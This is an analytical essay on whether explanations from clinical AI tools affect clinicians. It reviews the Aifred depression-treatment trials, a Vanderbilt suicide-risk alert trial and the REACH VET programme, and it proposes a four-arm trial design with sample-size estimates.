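
Explanations could have a different effect in a clinic than in an experiment. A psychiatrist with a real patient knows things that no vignette mentions, and she will see how the patient does. She has less time to read explanations than someone in an experiment, but if she uses the same tool for months, she may learn when to doubt it.

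### The Aifred tool before its trial

Aifred Health tested its depression software with actors, then with a few patients and finally in a randomised trial. The software shows clinicians their patients' questionnaire scores over time and guides them step by step through Canadian treatment guidelines. When clinicians reach the choice of drug, a model predicts the patient's chance of remission on each of several antidepressants. A short list shows which facts about the patient most influenced each prediction.

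In *Evaluating the Perceived Utility of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Clinical Decision Support System* (2021), Tanguay-Sela, Benrimoh and colleagues had 20 doctors use an AI decision support tool in ten-minute consultations with actors who played depressed patients. Twelve agreed that the model was useful for choosing treatment, and they picked one of its top two options 48% of the time. The doctors' trust tended to rise over three consultations. Because the patients were actors, the predictions could not be tested, so the rise probably reflects familiarity with the software more than evidence of its accuracy.

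The doctors' comments suggest that explanations can raise or lower trust. Two said they would have trusted the model more if they had known more about how it reached its results. Another trusted it less after seeing a listed factor that the doctor didn't think was predictive. All 20 doctors had access to the lists, so the study can't show how the lists affected trust overall.

The first test with patients took place in Quebec in 2020. Popescu, Golden and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, followed seven doctors and their 14 patients who completed the study. Each patient had one appointment without the tool, which averaged 19.5 minutes, and then two with it, which averaged 17.7 and 21.5 minutes. The doctors logged in every time they were supposed to, and opened the treatment guidance at 13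 of the 14 appointments in each of the two rounds with the tool. Lack of time evidently didn't stop them from using it, but they were paid volunteers and had research staff on hand to help.

Five of the seven doctors and eight of the 13 patients rated their trust in the tool at 4 or 5 out of 5. In interviews reported in *A mixed-methods feasibility study* (Qassim, Golden and colleagues, 2023), six doctors said they trusted the tool, although three said they didn't understand how the AI worked. Five trusted it because it agreed with their own opinions, much like the psychologists Kelly and colleagues interviewed, and one was "never surprised" by its recommendations.

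Four doctors said the Aifred tool had made them more open to drugs they would not otherwise have considered, so it seems to have done a little more than confirm what they already thought. This matters because a tool that only confirms doctors' views gives them little chance to learn whether it is right when they disagree. Patients had less to judge the tool by, because most appointments took place by phone and they couldn't see the predictions on the doctor's screen. One patient was happy to trust it "as long as it works", whether by magic or AI.

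### The Aifred trial

Benrimoh and colleagues randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine Canadian and American sites to work with or without the tool, software that applied the guidelines to each patient and predicted remission. Both groups received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results.

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression*, the trial's preprint by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, describes what those clinicians saw. The screen ranked eight antidepressants and two combinations by the patient's predicted chance of remission, and compared each figure with the patient's average across all ten. For each treatment, it listed the five questionnaire answers that mattered most to the prediction. The clinicians' training also included information about the system, including a warning that the model usually ranked escitalopram first and couldn't adjust its predictions after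 a treatment failed.

The model's accuracy was modest. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.65. Given one patient who recovered and one who didn't, the model would give the higher chance of remission to the patient who recovered about 65% of the time. The five listed answers came from a method that traces a prediction back through the network and scores each input's influence on it.

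Such a list explains the predicted chance of remission on one drug, but the clinician is choosing between drugs. If a patient's severe symptoms lower the predicted chance equally on all ten treatments, severity could top all ten lists without helping to explain why escitalopram ranks above sertraline. A list of the answers that most affected the difference in predicted remission between two drugs would be more useful.

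The trial's results favoured the tool:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 42 | 19 |
| In remission at the end | 12 (29%) | 0 |
| Symptoms at least halved | 17 (40%) | 3 (16%) |
| Average improvement on a 60-point depression scale | 12.0 | 4.9 |

The difference in remission was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but this result depends heavily on there being no remissions in the comparison group. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of that group, or roughly two people, to reach remission. With two remissions, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although patients who share a clinician may do similarly well or badly. The differences in the other two outcomes were borderline.

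The investigators calculated that they needed 325 patients, but they ran out of money after pandemic delays. Several of them worked for Aifred Health or owned shares in it, and they call for independent researchers to repeat the trial.

Clinicians looked at the predictions much less often than at the guidelines:

| Visit | Opened the guideline module | Opened the AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 67% |
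| Week 2 | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 47% | 0% |

This was mostly by design, because the predictions were meant to guide the first choice of treatment. But any benefit could easily have come from regular reminders to change a dose or switch drugs, rather than from predictions that clinicians usually saw once. Three of the 16 clinicians who used the tool with patients never opened the predictions, so they never saw the reasons given for them either.

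The preprint reports that clinicians chose treatments consistent with the predictions about as often as doctors had in the simulation with actors. On this point, the simulation seems to have reflected practice well. However, the model usually favoured escitalopram, which the guidelines already rate among the more effective first choices, so many prescriptions would have matched its advice anyway.

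The trial was also a poor test of repeated use. The 16 clinicians had 53 patients between them, about three each, so they had little chance to learn when the model was wrong. The preprint doesn't report clinicians' views of the tool, which were left for later analyses, so it can't show whether trust changed with experience.

The comparison between the groups therefore measures the combined effect of the guideline software, the predictions and the reasons. The preprint acknowledges that more groups could have separated these effects, but says adding them wasn't possible. Popescu and colleagues mention an unpublished project in which a control group used the software without its AI. That comparison could separate the AI's effect from that of the guidelines, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because removing the AI removes both the predictions and the reasons.

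### Pop-up alerts about suicide risk

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how the delivery of a risk alert affects what clinicians do. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used the health record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Patients with an estimated risk of at least 2% entered the trial, which covered 596 of 7,732 visits.

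In about half of these visits, chosen at random, an alert popped up on the clinician's screen. In the others, a side panel showed the label "elevated suicide risk score", and the same alert opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over that label. The label gave no reason for the score.

| | Pop-up | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
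| Clinician also documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians chose to assess risk about 11 times as often with the pop-up. The 18-fold increase reported in the paper is the ratio of the odds. Both groups had the same model and could open the same alert, so the difference comes from how the alert was delivered. The trial didn't compare alerts with and without reasons, so it can't show how any reasons in the alert affected clinicians.

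The result suggests that an explanation will have little effect if clinicians have to look for it. Only 4% acted on the side-panel alert, though others may have opened it and decided against an assessment. Researchers who put explanations behind a button could easily conclude that explanations don't matter, even though hardly anyone has read them.

The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of having the tool at all, since every clinician had it. In the same clinics a year earlier, 8% of comparable visits had a documented assessment. The rate in the trial was higher with the pop-up, at 22%, but oddly low with the side panel, at 4%. The published counts of documented assessments match the counts for clinicians who had chosen to assess risk through the alert, so they may leave out clinicians who asked about suicide without using the alert.

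With the pop-up, clinicians decided to assess risk 121 times but documented no assessment in 58 of those cases. Some may have asked about risk without recording it, and others may have clicked just to dismiss the alert.

The model probably also overstated the risk. Its average estimate was just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts within 30 days among the 561 patients, but the researchers recorded none. They may have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinician who kept getting these alerts would have good reason to trust them less. The 71 clinicians averaged only about eight flagged visits each over six months, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to alerts after years of use.

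### Repeated use in REACH VET

REACH VET is a better place to study long-term use. The programme flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Eagan's *National implementation of a suicide prevention outreach program* describes a dashboard from the programme's early years that listed flagged veterans and tracked what coordinators and clinicians did next. The description doesn't mention reasons for flagging each veteran.

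Clinicians review the care of almost every veteran REACH VET flags because the VHA requires it, whereas they could ignore the Vanderbilt alerts. An explanation can therefore hardly increase the number of REACH VET reviews, but it could still affect what a clinician looks for and whether she changes the patient's treatment.

Studies of REACH VET have examined the programme as a whole. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) note in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* that an earlier evaluation linked the programme to fewer nonfatal suicide attempts but found no association with deaths by suicide. Walsh and colleagues describe that evaluation as a before-and-after comparison, and knew of no randomised trial of a system like REACH VET. Any benefit could come from the extra contact with patients, regardless of what clinicians thought of the model.

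Another study, *Learning health systems*, examined how the VHA introduced REACH VET. It describes a comparison between standard support, such as policy memos and online training, and continuing individual advice for sites that were struggling to carry out the programme. The comparison tests how best to get staff to use REACH VET and, again, does not measure the effect of explanations.

### A trial that would isolate the explanation

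A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning clinicians to one of four versions of a tool. One would show no prediction. The other three would show the same model's prediction, one on its own, one with a general sentence about the tool, and one with reasons for the individual patient. The general sentence would work like the placebo in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment.

| Comparison | Effect it would isolate |
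|---|---|
| Prediction alone, compared with no prediction | Having the prediction |
| Prediction with a general sentence, compared with prediction alone | Seeing any text beside the result |
| Prediction with reasons for the patient, compared with prediction with a general sentence | The content of the reasons |

Every prediction would have to appear in the same way, and the developers couldn't update the model during the trial. The reasons should be visible without a click. Assigning clinicians rather than patients to each version would matter too, because a psychiatrist who has read the reasons for one patient may remember them when she sees the next.

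Researchers would also need to know when the tool was wrong, and they could find out by recording the mistakes it makes in normal use. They can't plant errors as they do in vignettes, since a false recommendation could harm someone. Benrimoh and colleagues considered it ethically questionable to give clinicians fake predictions. To find a suicide-risk tool's mistakes, a trained interviewer who hadn't seen the prediction could assess a random sample of patients, including some the clinician had decided not to assess. Otherwise the trial would miss patients whose risk the clinician had wrongly dismissed.

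For an antidepressant tool, researchers would have to compare how patients in each group did over several months. They could also ask clinicians every month how likely the tool's next prediction was to be right, and check the answers against its record. That would show whether explanations help clinicians learn when to trust the tool, and whether the effect fades with experience, as Rahman and colleagues expect.

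The main obstacle is size. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold:

patients per group = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the remission rates in the two groups, *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *r* measures how similar outcomes are among patients of the same clinician. The Aifred investigators assumed remission rates of 35% and 55%, seven patients per clinician and an *r* of 0.05. The formula gives 162 patients per group, or about 325 in total, which matches their target.

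An explanation would probably have a much smaller effect than a whole tool. If adding explanations raised remission from 30% to 35%, a trial comparing only two versions of a tool would need about 2,400 patients per group under the same assumptions. That is nearly 4,800 patients and about 680 clinicians in total, whereas the Aifred trial analysed 61 patients.

A trial that measured decisions could be smaller. Suppose clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 42% of flagged visits without reasons and 52% with them. With eight flagged visits per clinician and the same *r*, the trial would need about 1,400 visits across two groups, a little over twice as many as in the Vanderbilt trial. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians are likely to differ a lot in how readily they ask about suicide. REACH VET flags enough patients for a trial of this size, but VHA clinicians already review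 almost all of them, so the VHA would have to measure changes in care instead.
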